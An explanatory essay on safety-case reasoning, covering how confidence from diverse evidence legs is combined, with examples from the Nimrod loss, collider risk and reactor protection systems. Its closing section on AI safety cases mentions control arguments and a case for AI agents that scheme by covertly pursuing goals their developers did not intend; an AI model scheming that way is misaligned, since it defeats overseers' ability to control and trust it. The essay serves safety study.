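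Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases encourage this bias, because people asked to argue that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is. She would rather engineers looked for ways the system could be unsafe.

Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, gives the physical cause as leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. According to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the aircraft's safety case, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

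The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the inquiry's report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. It was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Three organisations gave little more protection than one because they all drew the same reassuring conclusion from the same flying record. Such a record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare combination of a fuel leak and a hot pipe.

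The inquiry described the safety case as an "archaeological" exercise, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Staff searched for old design documents that would show the aircraft was safe, and did little new analysis to find gaps. The ministry and QinetiQ also failed to ask "some intelligent questions". In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "prior assumptions of safety" among many faults in military safety cases. Others included obscure language, audits that looked only at process, and too little involvement of the people who operated the equipment.

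The Nimrod case supports Leveson's description of the danger, but the inquiry judged that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, according to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The inquiry made that judgement with hindsight, though an engineer can find a hazard like a hot pipe near fuel by looking. It recommended calling the documents "Risk Cases" instead, which makes it clearer that their authors should look for risks.

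Defenders of safety cases also point out that a written argument gives critics something definite to attack. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, reviewers record each specific doubt as a "defeater", and the authors have to answer it or change the argument. This helps only if the reviewers try to find defeaters, and appointing an independent adviser, as the Nimrod project did, doesn't guarantee that they will.

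A physics experiment shows that a deliberate check can expose this bias. Jeng describes how a group led by William Fairbank searched for free quarks, particles expected to carry one third of an electron's charge. The group measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and 0.328 on three metal spheres, almost exactly the expected fractions. Turning the raw data into charges required complicated calculations, so the group then added a secret random number to the data and removed it only after finishing the calculations. The new charges were 0.189 and 0.253, which fitted neither the quark theory nor any other major theory.

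## Rules for combining the legs into one figure

An assessor who gets 95% confidence in a claim from one leg and 90% from another will usually want a single figure for both, even if the legs may share a weakness. Safety engineers have proposed several rules for combining the two figures. For these legs, the results range from 85% to 100%, depending on each rule's assumptions about how the legs support the claim and how their errors are related.

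### One pair of legs, six answers

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging routines that the developers disabled but a fault could switch back on. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis gives 90%.

Bloomfield and Rushby picture everything that might make the claim false as a rectangle. A leg that gives 95% confidence rules out 95% of its area. Confidence from both legs is the area that at least one of them rules out. To find it, one adds the two areas and subtracts the overlap, which would otherwise count twice:

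confidence from both = 95% + 90% − overlap.

If the legs are independent, static analysis rules out 90% of the area that testing rules out and 90% of the rest. The overlap is then 85.5% and the total is 99.5%. Multiplying the doubts is a quicker way to get the same answer, since 5% of 10% is 0.5%. But if static analysis rules out only what testing also rules out, the overlap is 90% and the total is 95%, the same as for testing alone.

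When nobody knows the overlap, the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the extremes. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller leg. It also cannot be smaller than the amount by which the two legs together exceed 100%. For any legs A and B, therefore,

max(A, B) ≤ confidence from both ≤ min(100%, A + B).

For testing and static analysis, the combined figure ranges from 95% to 100%. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the range is much wider for weak legs. Two legs of 49% give 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be from 49%, if they overlap completely, to 98%, if they do not overlap at all.

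Measured by doubt, however, strong legs are more sensitive to the assumption of independence. If the legs are not independent, the doubt for the two weak legs could be 51% instead of 26%, about twice as much, while for testing and static analysis it could be 5% instead of 0.5%, ten times as much.

The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What it assumes | Confidence from 95% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
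| Add the doubts | Both legs must be right, and they are never wrong together | 85% |
| Multiply the confidences | Both legs must be right, and their errors are independent | 85.5% |
| Take the average | Each leg covers a separate half of the claim | 92.5% |
| Take the higher figure | One right leg is enough, but one leg's coverage lies inside the other's | 95% |
| Multiply the doubts | One right leg is enough, and their errors are independent | 99.5% |
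| Add the confidences, up to 100% | One right leg is enough, and they are never wrong together | 100% |

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend summing doubts or multiplying confidences, but now do so only in special cases. Under either rule, confidence shrinks with every layer of the argument, and adding a second leg always makes the argument look weaker.

### Doubt about independence

An assessor may not be sure that the legs are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby state independence as a sideclaim and multiply the combined confidence in the legs by the confidence in that sideclaim. If the assessor is 90% confident that testing and static analysis are different enough, a combined confidence of 99.5% falls to 0.9 × 99.5%, or about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

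But 89.5% is less than the 95% from testing alone, so an assessor who believed the figure would do better to discard the static analysis. Under this rule, the second leg helps only if confidence in the sideclaim is above 95.5%.

Multiplying treats the claim as having no support if the sideclaim is false. This is reasonable for some sideclaims, such as the earlier one that engineers measured test coverage on the executable code. But if the legs overlap more than expected, the tests still give the claim some support.

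An alternative, which is not in Bloomfield and Rushby's report, is to average the two cases. With a 90% chance that the legs are independent and a 10% chance that one lies inside the other,

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%.

This calculation uses the lowest figure the Fréchet bounds allow whenever independence fails. It also assumes that 95% confidence in testing is still justified in that case, which is harder to defend. If the legs are linked because both relied on the same incomplete list of the program's modules, the assessor should trust each of them less. If confidence in testing then fell to 50%, the average would be about 94.6%.

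The choice of rule can greatly affect the estimated risk. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest averaging the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong, weighted by confidence in the argument. Suppose a protection system fails once in 10,000 demands if its safety argument is right and once in ten if it is wrong. Its average probability of failure on demand is then about 1 in 1,700 with 99.5% confidence, 1 in 950 with 99.05%, and 1 in 95 with 89.5%.

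### Counting the starting point twice

So far, each leg's figure has stood for what that leg rules out. But when assessors say that a leg leaves them 90% confident, the figure normally includes their initial confidence, called the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that confidence may be high after seeing the evidence simply because it was high before. Their 2025 report nevertheless uses confidence after seeing the evidence as the figure carried to higher levels of the argument. Multiplying the doubts from two such figures counts the prior twice.

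Bayes' theorem shows how large the error can be. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9. A favourable result multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how much more likely the result is if the claim is true. If the legs are conditionally independent, their factors multiply, and so

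odds after both = (odds after A alone × odds after B alone) / odds before either.

The division removes the extra copy of the starting odds. Bloomfield and Rushby do not use this formula for their diversity rule. The next table applies the formula to two legs, each of which would raise confidence to 90% on its own. The middle column assumes that good systems always pass.

| Confidence before either leg | Share of bad systems that each leg wrongly passes | Confidence after both legs |
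|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 44.4% | 95.3% |

If 800 of 1,000 systems are good, a leg that leaves 90% confidence passes all 800 and about 89 of the 200 bad ones. The other leg is equally lenient and passes about 40 of those 89, so 800 of the remaining 840 systems are good. If only 200 of the 1,000 were good, a leg would have to reject all but 22 of the 800 bad systems to leave 90% confidence, and an equally strict second leg would pass hardly any of those 22.

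Multiplying the doubts gives 99% in every row, which is correct only if confidence started at 45%. The error is worst for assessors who already trusted the system, because they need only weak evidence to reach 90%. For testing and static analysis, a starting confidence of 80% gives 97.7% after both legs. The remaining doubt, 2.3%, is more than four times the 0.5% that multiplying gives.

If confidence was already 90% at the start, a static analysis that leaves it at 90% adds nothing, and both legs together give 95%. If the starting confidence was higher than 90%, the analysis is evidence against the claim, and the combined figure falls below 95%. The lower Fréchet bound therefore isn't guaranteed to hold for figures that include a prior.

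One solution is to record how much each leg changes the odds. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper recommends measures of this kind for judging evidence. One comes from the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

weight of evidence = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where C is the claim and E the evidence. The weights of conditionally independent legs simply add up, whatever the assessor believed beforehand.

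The same paper gives a formula that works without independence. If E₁ is the evidence from one leg and E₂ the evidence from another, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The right-hand side is large when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but unsurprising if the claim were also true. After thousands of successful tests, one more success is expected, so it adds little. A clean result from a different method might be more surprising, so it can add more.

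### Must both legs be sound?

Assessors who multiply doubts calculate the chance that at least one leg is right. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby accept the claim only if both legs are sound. They admit that requiring both legs while multiplying doubts departs from the usual link between logic and probability, in which "and" corresponds to multiplying confidences. They avoid the problem by having assessors look for objections and decide whether every step of the argument is sound before calculating a figure.

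For testing and static analysis, the two standards give very different results. If the legs are independent, the chance that both are right is 85.5%, so an assessor can be 99.5% confident in the claim and also believe there is a 14.5% chance that at least one leg is wrong. These beliefs are consistent because a program can be free of unreachable code even if the static analysis was faulty.

The difference matters most when somebody finds a mistake later. Suppose the engineers discover, a year after the system enters service, that the static analysis was worthless. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, the case is no longer sound and the engineers have to repair it, even though testing alone still gives 95% confidence in the claim.

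A harmless mistake can therefore cause a good case to fail. A sensible compromise would be to require both legs when granting a licence, and to use the combined figure to judge how urgently a leg needs repair if it fails later.

### Belief, disbelief and ignorance

A reader cannot tell from a figure of 70% whether the other 30% reflects evidence against the claim or a lack of evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, separates the two by dividing belief among "true", "false" and "undecided".

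Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, describe a method of this type by Ayoub and colleagues. In their example, two legs support the claim that a hazard is rare enough. An analysis of possible causes gives 0.7 for the claim, 0.1 against and 0.2 undecided, while testing gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

Dempster's rule multiplies each of one leg's numbers by each of the other's. The products for which both legs favour the claim, or one favours it and the other is undecided, add up to 0.66. Those for which the legs contradict each other add up to 0.19. The rule discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest, so support for the claim is 0.66 / 0.81, or 0.815. Multiplying the legs' doubts and subtracting the result from 1 would give 0.85.

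Ayoub and colleagues take a weighted average for complementary arguments, where each branch covers a different hazard. Guiochet and colleagues also use belief theory but leave out disbelief, because they assume that a finished safety case contains no evidence against itself. Their rule for alternative arguments scales each leg by how strongly it bears on the claim, then in effect multiplies the doubts.

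Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, show why this scaling is useful. Their engineers are 90% sure that the test results for a complex algorithm are right, but think that such results give only 17% support for its correctness. They are only 50% sure of a formal proof, because no expert has checked it yet, but a correct proof would fully support the claim. The formula gives a combined figure of about 58%. Becoming certain of the test results would add less than one percentage point, while raising confidence in the proof to 90% would bring the total to about 92%.

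Dempster's rule combines the 95% and 90% legs into 99.5% if the remaining belief is undecided and 99.4% if all of it is against the claim. Bayes' theorem also gives 99.4% for a starting confidence of 50%.

A more recent method, from *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), gives a noticeably lower figure. It uses subjective logic, which also separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The method distinguishes two sources of evidence for the same claim (similar to legs) from two safety measures of which either is enough (similar to barriers). It combines legs by "fusion", which has one version for independent evidence and another for dependent evidence.

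In subjective logic, r favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of r / (r + 2). Two legs with beliefs of 95% and 90% are therefore equivalent to 38 and 18 favourable observations. The rule for combining independent evidence adds these, and the total of 56 gives a belief of 96.6%. The rule for dependent evidence averages them, and the average of 28 gives 93.3%, which is less than the stronger leg alone.

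Pooling makes sense for two runs of the same kind of test. It probably undervalues a proof combined with tests, since each can rule out mistakes the other would never reveal. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real evidence is often not independent, for instance when several measurements rely on the same dataset or AI model. They leave a proper treatment of this to future work.

### Networks and hidden links

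Bayesian networks, such as the one Littlewood and Wright used, can represent a link between legs directly. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple rules for most steps of an argument and a network where the parts depend on each other in complicated ways. In their example of a network for testing, which uses invented probabilities, the system has a 98.5% chance of being correct before the tests and 99.5% after passing them. The tests are not very discriminating, since a faulty system passes 33% of the time. This falls to 13% if the engineers first make sure that the specification is easy to test.

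Some researchers generate a network automatically from the diagram of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby object that these diagrams do not show how the legs are linked, so a person has to add the links. Hobbs and colleagues propose labelling each piece of evidence with the people and equipment behind it. They had seen a finished safety case in which a test instrument turned out to be wrongly calibrated, which cast doubt on results in many branches.

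The paper tests its labels on a safety case for a train control system with 42 pieces of evidence. A program flagged that a fictional reviewer had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. It then found her other approvals, which included nearly all the verification reports, and calculated that doubting them would cut confidence in the main claim by 67.68%. The paper warns against such spurious precision and puts more emphasis on which links cause a large drop than on its exact size.

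Effort is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber estimated in 2026 how the effort of using Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory and a third method, Certus, grows with the size of the argument. Certus can require the most complex decisions in the worst case, but takes less effort than the other two on average.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway, two researchers at NASA, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence. They slightly changed the inventors' examples and checked whether the answers were still believable. For nine methods, they found a case where the answer was not believable. They had no suitable example to work from for the other three.

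In one test of Ayoub and colleagues' method, a system has 21 hazards, and good evidence shows that the engineers have dealt with each of them. Confidence that the system is safe is 0.801. If the proof for one hazard turns out to be worthless, confidence falls only to 0.765. If operating records show instead that another hazard occurs far too often, it falls to 0.777. In the second case, Dempster's rule cuts support for the claim about that hazard from 0.815 to 0.326, but overall confidence changes little because the method then averages over all 21 hazards.

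The result also depends on how the engineers count hazards. In an example where one proof was worthless, Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one and reported that confidence fell from 0.765 to 0.079. They appear to have divided the total for the remaining three claims by 21 rather than 3. The method's formula gives 0.555, which is still a large drop for a change in counting.

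Another method, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a standard Bayesian network. If confidence that the engineers have found all the hazards falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety drops only from 90% to 86%.

A checklist-based method has a flaw that matters for independence. Its score depends on whether different people compiled and checked the list of hazards and whether records show their training, so two incompetent engineers who worked separately and attended their courses would earn a very high score.

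### The reply

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their method never calculates confidence for such arguments, because an assessor who found a worthless proof or an unexplained accident record would reject the argument as unsound and have to resolve the problem first. Their multiplication rule also gives a much lower result when there is strong doubt that the list of hazards is complete. If confidence in the treatment of the listed hazards is 90%, the result is 89.9% when the list is almost certainly complete and 0.09% when it is almost certainly incomplete.

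The reply works well against extreme examples but less well against moderate ones. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that each of 19 hazards is under control and 60% confident about a twentieth, and all 20 are equally important. The average is 93%, which looks reassuring. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the figures to draw attention to weak points like this, but an assessor can see them only in the separate figures.

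Graydon and Holloway also showed that averages depend on how an argument is divided. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten claims of 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. Their objection holds for test campaigns, but dividing one hazard into ten narrower ones need not make it harder to control.

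None of this addresses the broader complaint that nobody has shown the figures to be accurate. Graydon and Holloway found only two attempts to check a method with other people. In one, 31 students judged simple arguments, and their answers typically differed from the method's by about one step on a verbal scale. However, the researchers had used the same answers to tune the method. In the other, after a presentation, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate, which shows only that they found it plausible.

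Bloomfield and Rushby defend the use of numbers by citing the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood "fair chance" differently. They also concede that managers relied on misleading figures before the Challenger disaster, despite their engineers' worries about the seals. Graydon and Holloway would want to see whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, whether equally good arguments for the same system score alike, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's report contains worked examples but none of these tests.

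## Building legs that fail for different reasons

Engineers can often gain more by changing the legs than by refining the calculation, because the combined figure depends heavily on what the legs share. They can write a second leg on the assumption that the first has failed, make it support a different kind of claim, or give it to different people with different tools. If the legs may still share a weakness, an assessor can fall back on claims that do not rely on independence.

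### A leg that assumes the other has failed

The Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, collides protons at almost the speed of light. Some theories with extra dimensions of space predicted that these collisions could create microscopic black holes. Before the collider started up in 2008, some people feared that one of these black holes might stay inside the Earth and consume it.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) begins with the reason most physicists were not worried about such black holes. According to a theory by Stephen Hawking, black holes radiate energy and shrink, and one this small should disappear in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Physicists have derived the effect in several ways. It also fits the general principle in quantum mechanics that heavy objects decay into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it,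 and no such law would protect these black holes.

Giddings and Mangano then suppose that all of this is wrong and that the black holes are stable. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce, so they should already have made the same black holes. These would move fast and might fly through the planet, whereas some of the collider's might be slow enough to stay. But a black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth anyway, and the Earth has survived. A stable black hole could therefore be dangerous only if it also lost its charge.

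The danger from stable, uncharged black holes depends on the distance beyond which the extra dimensions no longer affect gravity. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole could not grow significantly within the solar system's natural lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of burnt-out stars, long before they reached their observed ages. The two ranges overlap and together cover every possible distance.

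Neutron stars are denser still, but their magnetic fields slow incoming cosmic rays too much for them to settle the question. Many white dwarfs have the same problem, but *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the dispute, explains that Giddings and Mangano found eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. They also assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star, both of which were unfavourable to their conclusion.

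Proof that black holes do not evaporate would leave the white dwarf argument as strong as before and strengthen the argument about charged black holes. Loss of charge depends on quantum principles like those behind evaporation, and Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which a black hole loses its charge but does not evaporate. The black holes evaporate if these principles are right, and probably keep their charge and stop inside the Earth if they are wrong. This is a real example of the negative dependence that Bloomfield and Littlewood considered for safety legs.

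The arguments are still not fully independent. Both cosmic-ray arguments depend on cosmic rays having made black holes about as often as expected, and the same two people did all the calculations. The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The survival of white dwarfs is better evidence in this respect, since people could still exist if distant white dwarfs had been destroyed.

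The strategy also requires its users to say exactly how the first leg fails. The physicist Plaga soon raised a possible risk from "metastable" black holes, which would last for a while before decaying, and Giddings and Mangano had to answer him separately in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). The strategy takes a lot of work too. Most of their original paper, which is more than 80 pages long, deals with a situation they consider practically impossible.

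### The chance that an argument is flawed

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small can describe the real risk only if the argument behind it contains no mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two possibilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound argument) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed argument) × P(flawed).

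Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible flaw. This calculation has the same form as Bloomfield and Littlewood's bound for a single leg, but it does not assume that catastrophe is certain if the argument is flawed.

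A figure of 1 in 1,000 for a flaw seems reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They concede that physicists may make fewer mistakes, but they also give an example from physics. The safety argument for an earlier American collider, the RHIC, had about 30 steps and put one risk below two in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the argument did not account for the problem with using the Earth's survival as evidence. They corrected the argument, and their new estimate of the risk was even lower.

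The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody knows it. They nevertheless concluded that the safety report for the Large Hadron Collider should not be treated as final. They also praised the report's use of successive arguments, each of which gives some protection if the one before it fails.

Extending their formula shows how much a second argument helps. Suppose the second argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is one in a billion if at least one argument is sound. If flaws in the two arguments are independent, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. If a flaw in the first raises the chance of a flaw in the second to 10%, the total risk is about one in ten million, roughly 50 times the risk with independent flaws.

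### A simple channel that may be perfect

In *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, Littlewood (2000) proposed another way to reduce dependence, by having the two legs support different kinds of claim. This approach requires two protection channels in the plant, so it adds a barrier as well as evidence. One channel is complex and will contain faults, so engineers test it to estimate its probability of failure on demand (pfd). The other is so simple that it may have no faults, and engineers try to show this by analysis and proof.

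Littlewood got the idea from Sizewell B, where the primary system was too complex for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults, but the secondary system was simple enough to make that claim plausible. Littlewood and Rushby developed the mathematics in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). They call a channel "perfect" if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it ran.

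Let f be the pfd of the complex channel and g the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = f × g.

The last step is valid because the simple channel was either perfect or imperfect when it was finished, and the next demand cannot change that. If f is known, learning that the simple channel has a fault does not change the chance that the complex channel will fail on the next demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), who later extended the model, compare this to drawing one ball from an urn of possible demands and another from an urn of programs the developers might have written.

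The pfds of two ordinary channels cannot simply be multiplied. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel independently fails on 10% of the hard ones but never on the others. Each channel has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, but both fail together once in 10,000 demands, not once in a million. If the second channel is instead a simple one with a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's probability of failing on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000. This holds even if an imperfect simple channel would fail every time the first channel does.

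A similar split works for a single program. Its chance of failure is the probability that it is imperfect multiplied by its probability of failure on demand (pfd) if it is imperfect. A proof can reduce the first number, and tests can reduce the second.

### Why beliefs about the two numbers may be linked

An assessor does not know f and g, and the same misunderstanding could make both larger. Here is an example with invented numbers:

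| Did the engineers understand the plant? | Probability | pfd of complex channel (f) | Chance that simple channel is imperfect (g) | Maximum system failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 0.0005 | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| No | 10% | 0.0055 | 5.5% | 30.25 |
| Assessor does not know | – | 0.001 | 1% | 3.25 |

Multiplying the averages in the last row would give 1 failure per 100,000, less than a third of the correct bound.

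Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. They assume that such a fault makes the system fail every time, and that C accounts for any link between the assessor's beliefs. The bound is then C + (1 − C) × f × g, where f and g are now the assessor's averages if there is no common fault. With C at 1 in 100,000, f at 1 in 1,000 and g at 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000, some 200 times worse than the 1 in 10 million that Sizewell B's two systems had to achieve together.

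Improving both channels would not help much, because the bound cannot fall below C. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that C is very difficult to assess, and that nobody has experience in estimating the probability of imperfection either. They also argue that only common faults should link an assessor's beliefs about the two channels. Zhao and colleagues, including Littlewood, later described another link. If the complex channel fails, an assessor may suspect that the whole problem is difficult and that the simple channel is less likely to be sound.

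Another method needs no estimate of C. If an assessor is 95% confident that f is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that g is too, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 1 in 100 million, however the two beliefs are linked. But the system may be very bad in the other 15% of cases, so a plant's risk analysis cannot simply use 1 in 100 million as the pfd.

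Tests alone can do little to establish that a program is perfect, because a long run of successes may only mean that it fails extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest claiming "quasi-perfection", a pfd below some tiny threshold, which adds at most that threshold to the bound. They give the example of 1 in 10,000, which would give a reactor system a 99% chance of surviving 100 demands in 50 years. But in the earlier example, that threshold would raise the bound from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000, so it would have to be far lower.

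The simple channel has to stay simple, which limits what it can do, and engineers have to replace it entirely if a test reveals a single failure. It can also act when it shouldn't. In 1997, while the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus were trying to recover from a series of stalls, a monitor classified the aircraft's real roll rate as impossible and triggered a reset that blanked the cockpit displays.

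Designers may make one channel depend on another to avoid false alarms. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps could not transmit its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its readings only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to prevent false alarms, because the fuel computers normally had better data.

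### Separate people, tools and methods

Separate teams protect against mistakes that one person makes and another probably would not, such as using the wrong unit or introducing a software bug. Ord and colleagues think independent replication is the most effective way to remove many such errors. They also recommend that a "red" team try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team assesses it objectively, with repeated rounds of mutual criticism. This gives some people a reason to look for evidence of danger, which the organisations behind the Nimrod safety case lacked.

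Aviation guidance reserves most of this effort for software whose failure would be most dangerous. In a 2017 talk, Rushby counted the objectives in DO-178C, which covers software in airliners. At the highest level, developers have to meet 71 objectives, 33 of them "with independence", meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. At level D, where a failure matters much less, they have to meet 26, 5 of them with independence.

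Separate teams can still struggle with the same difficult cases. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd* mentions a stronger approach, in which managers impose different development procedures on the teams in the hope that cases that are hard with one method will be easier with the other. This happened with some faults in the railway signalling experiment.

Neither approach helps if both teams receive the same wrong requirements. Littlewood and Rushby recommend checking properties taken directly from the safety case instead of each component's detailed requirements, because critical software usually meets those requirements and the faults are often in the requirements themselves. On the A340, a monitor could have checked whether the fuel was properly distributed among the tanks.

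Engineers could separate a proof from a test campaign in the same way. If the oracle (the method of judging test responses) checks only whether the simulated reactor stays within safe temperatures and pressures, it does not need the software specification used for the proof. It still depends on the simulator and on the limits being right. It also needs experts who understand the plant but did not help write the specification, and there may be few of them.

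### Claims that do not need independence

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, tells assessors to use the Fréchet bounds for safety controls unless they have shown that the controls are independent. For legs, an assessor can report the range between full overlap and independence. In the earlier example of a proof and a test campaign, this range is 90% to 98.1%. The legs fail at both ends if the regulator requires 99%. If the regulator requires 85%, they pass at both ends, so nobody needs to settle how closely they are linked.

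The link matters only if the requirement lies in between. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "what if" calculations here. If the requirement is 95%, solving the formula for the proof and the tests shows that the joint assumption doubt r must be no more than 4.4%. The specification has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the two legs are good enough if the tests' assumptions also fail in no more than 44% of the cases where it is wrong. Experts may find this easier to judge than whether the legs are exactly independent.

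An assessor who cannot judge even that can claim only what the stronger leg supports. The second leg then adds nothing to the numerical claim, though it can still reveal faults. The claim also depends on the estimate for the stronger leg, which may be too optimistic.

### A second leg or a longer test

Supporting a claim that is ten times stronger takes about ten times as many tests, but doubling the number of tests is enough to reduce the evidence doubt α for the same claim from 10% to 1%.

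Even an endless test can remove no more than α(1 − p) of the total doubt, where p is the assumption doubt. A second test campaign of the same length, with a different simulator and oracle, removes (1 − α)(p − r). It is therefore better than any extension of the first campaign when

(1 − α)(p − r) > α(1 − p).

For small doubts, this means roughly that p − r is greater than α. With p at 10%, the two options compare as follows:

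| Failure-free tests so far | Most doubt that further tests could remove | Doubt removed by a second campaign, r = 5% | Doubt removed by a second campaign, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,302 | 9 points | 4.5 points | 8.1 points |
| 4,603 | 0.9 points | about 5 points | 8.9 points |
| 6,905 | 0.09 points | 5 points | 9 points |

By 4,603 tests, the second campaign is clearly worth more, even if its assumptions fail in half the cases where the first campaign's do. A proof can be worth adding much earlier. After 2,302 tests, which give 81% confidence, adding a proof whose specification has a 10% chance of being wrong raises confidence to at least 90%, the most that endless testing could guarantee, even if the two legs' assumptions always fail together.

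However, some kinds of evidence take much more work to produce than others. On the Sizewell B test rig, 2,301 more tests would take about eight days, while the analysis of the software took about 250 person-years. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using their confidence figures to compare the effort involved at different levels of risk.

Developers face a similar choice when they can afford either two different programs or one very thoroughly tested program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, report that in experiments the diverse programs were more reliable on average. Developers can't tell from that average which option is the better use of a particular project's budget.

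Engineers can also spend the money on checking the first leg's assumptions, for instance by feeding known failures to the oracle to see whether it reports them. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula, r replaces p when engineers add a second test campaign. Reducing p from 10% to 5% through such checks therefore gives the same confidence as a second campaign with r at 5%, and probably costs less. But a second campaign with a different oracle may also reveal a mistake that engineers did not think to check for.

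## Inability, propensity and safeguard legs in AI safety cases

A proof and a test campaign for reactor software both concern how often the same program fails. AI developers usually use each leg to support a different claim: that a model cannot cause a given harm, that it is not disposed to, or that safeguards would stop it. If any one of these claims is true, the model will not cause that harm.

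*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments about advanced AI into four categories and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a reliable security firm vouches for its safety (deference). Control corresponds to the safeguard leg and trustworthiness to the propensity leg. Deference means relying on AI advisers to judge other AI systems, so developers would first need a trustworthiness argument for the advisers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the categories in roughly this order as models became more powerful.

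Other researchers soon developed parts of the scheme. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched an early case as an inability argument, divided according to several capabilities that the model must not have. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out such an argument in detail for cyber attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. In the same year, Balesni and colleagues applied a similar division to AI agents that scheme, meaning agents that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. As a precaution, Balesni and colleagues assumed that the agent had such goals, so their case did not rely on its good disposition.

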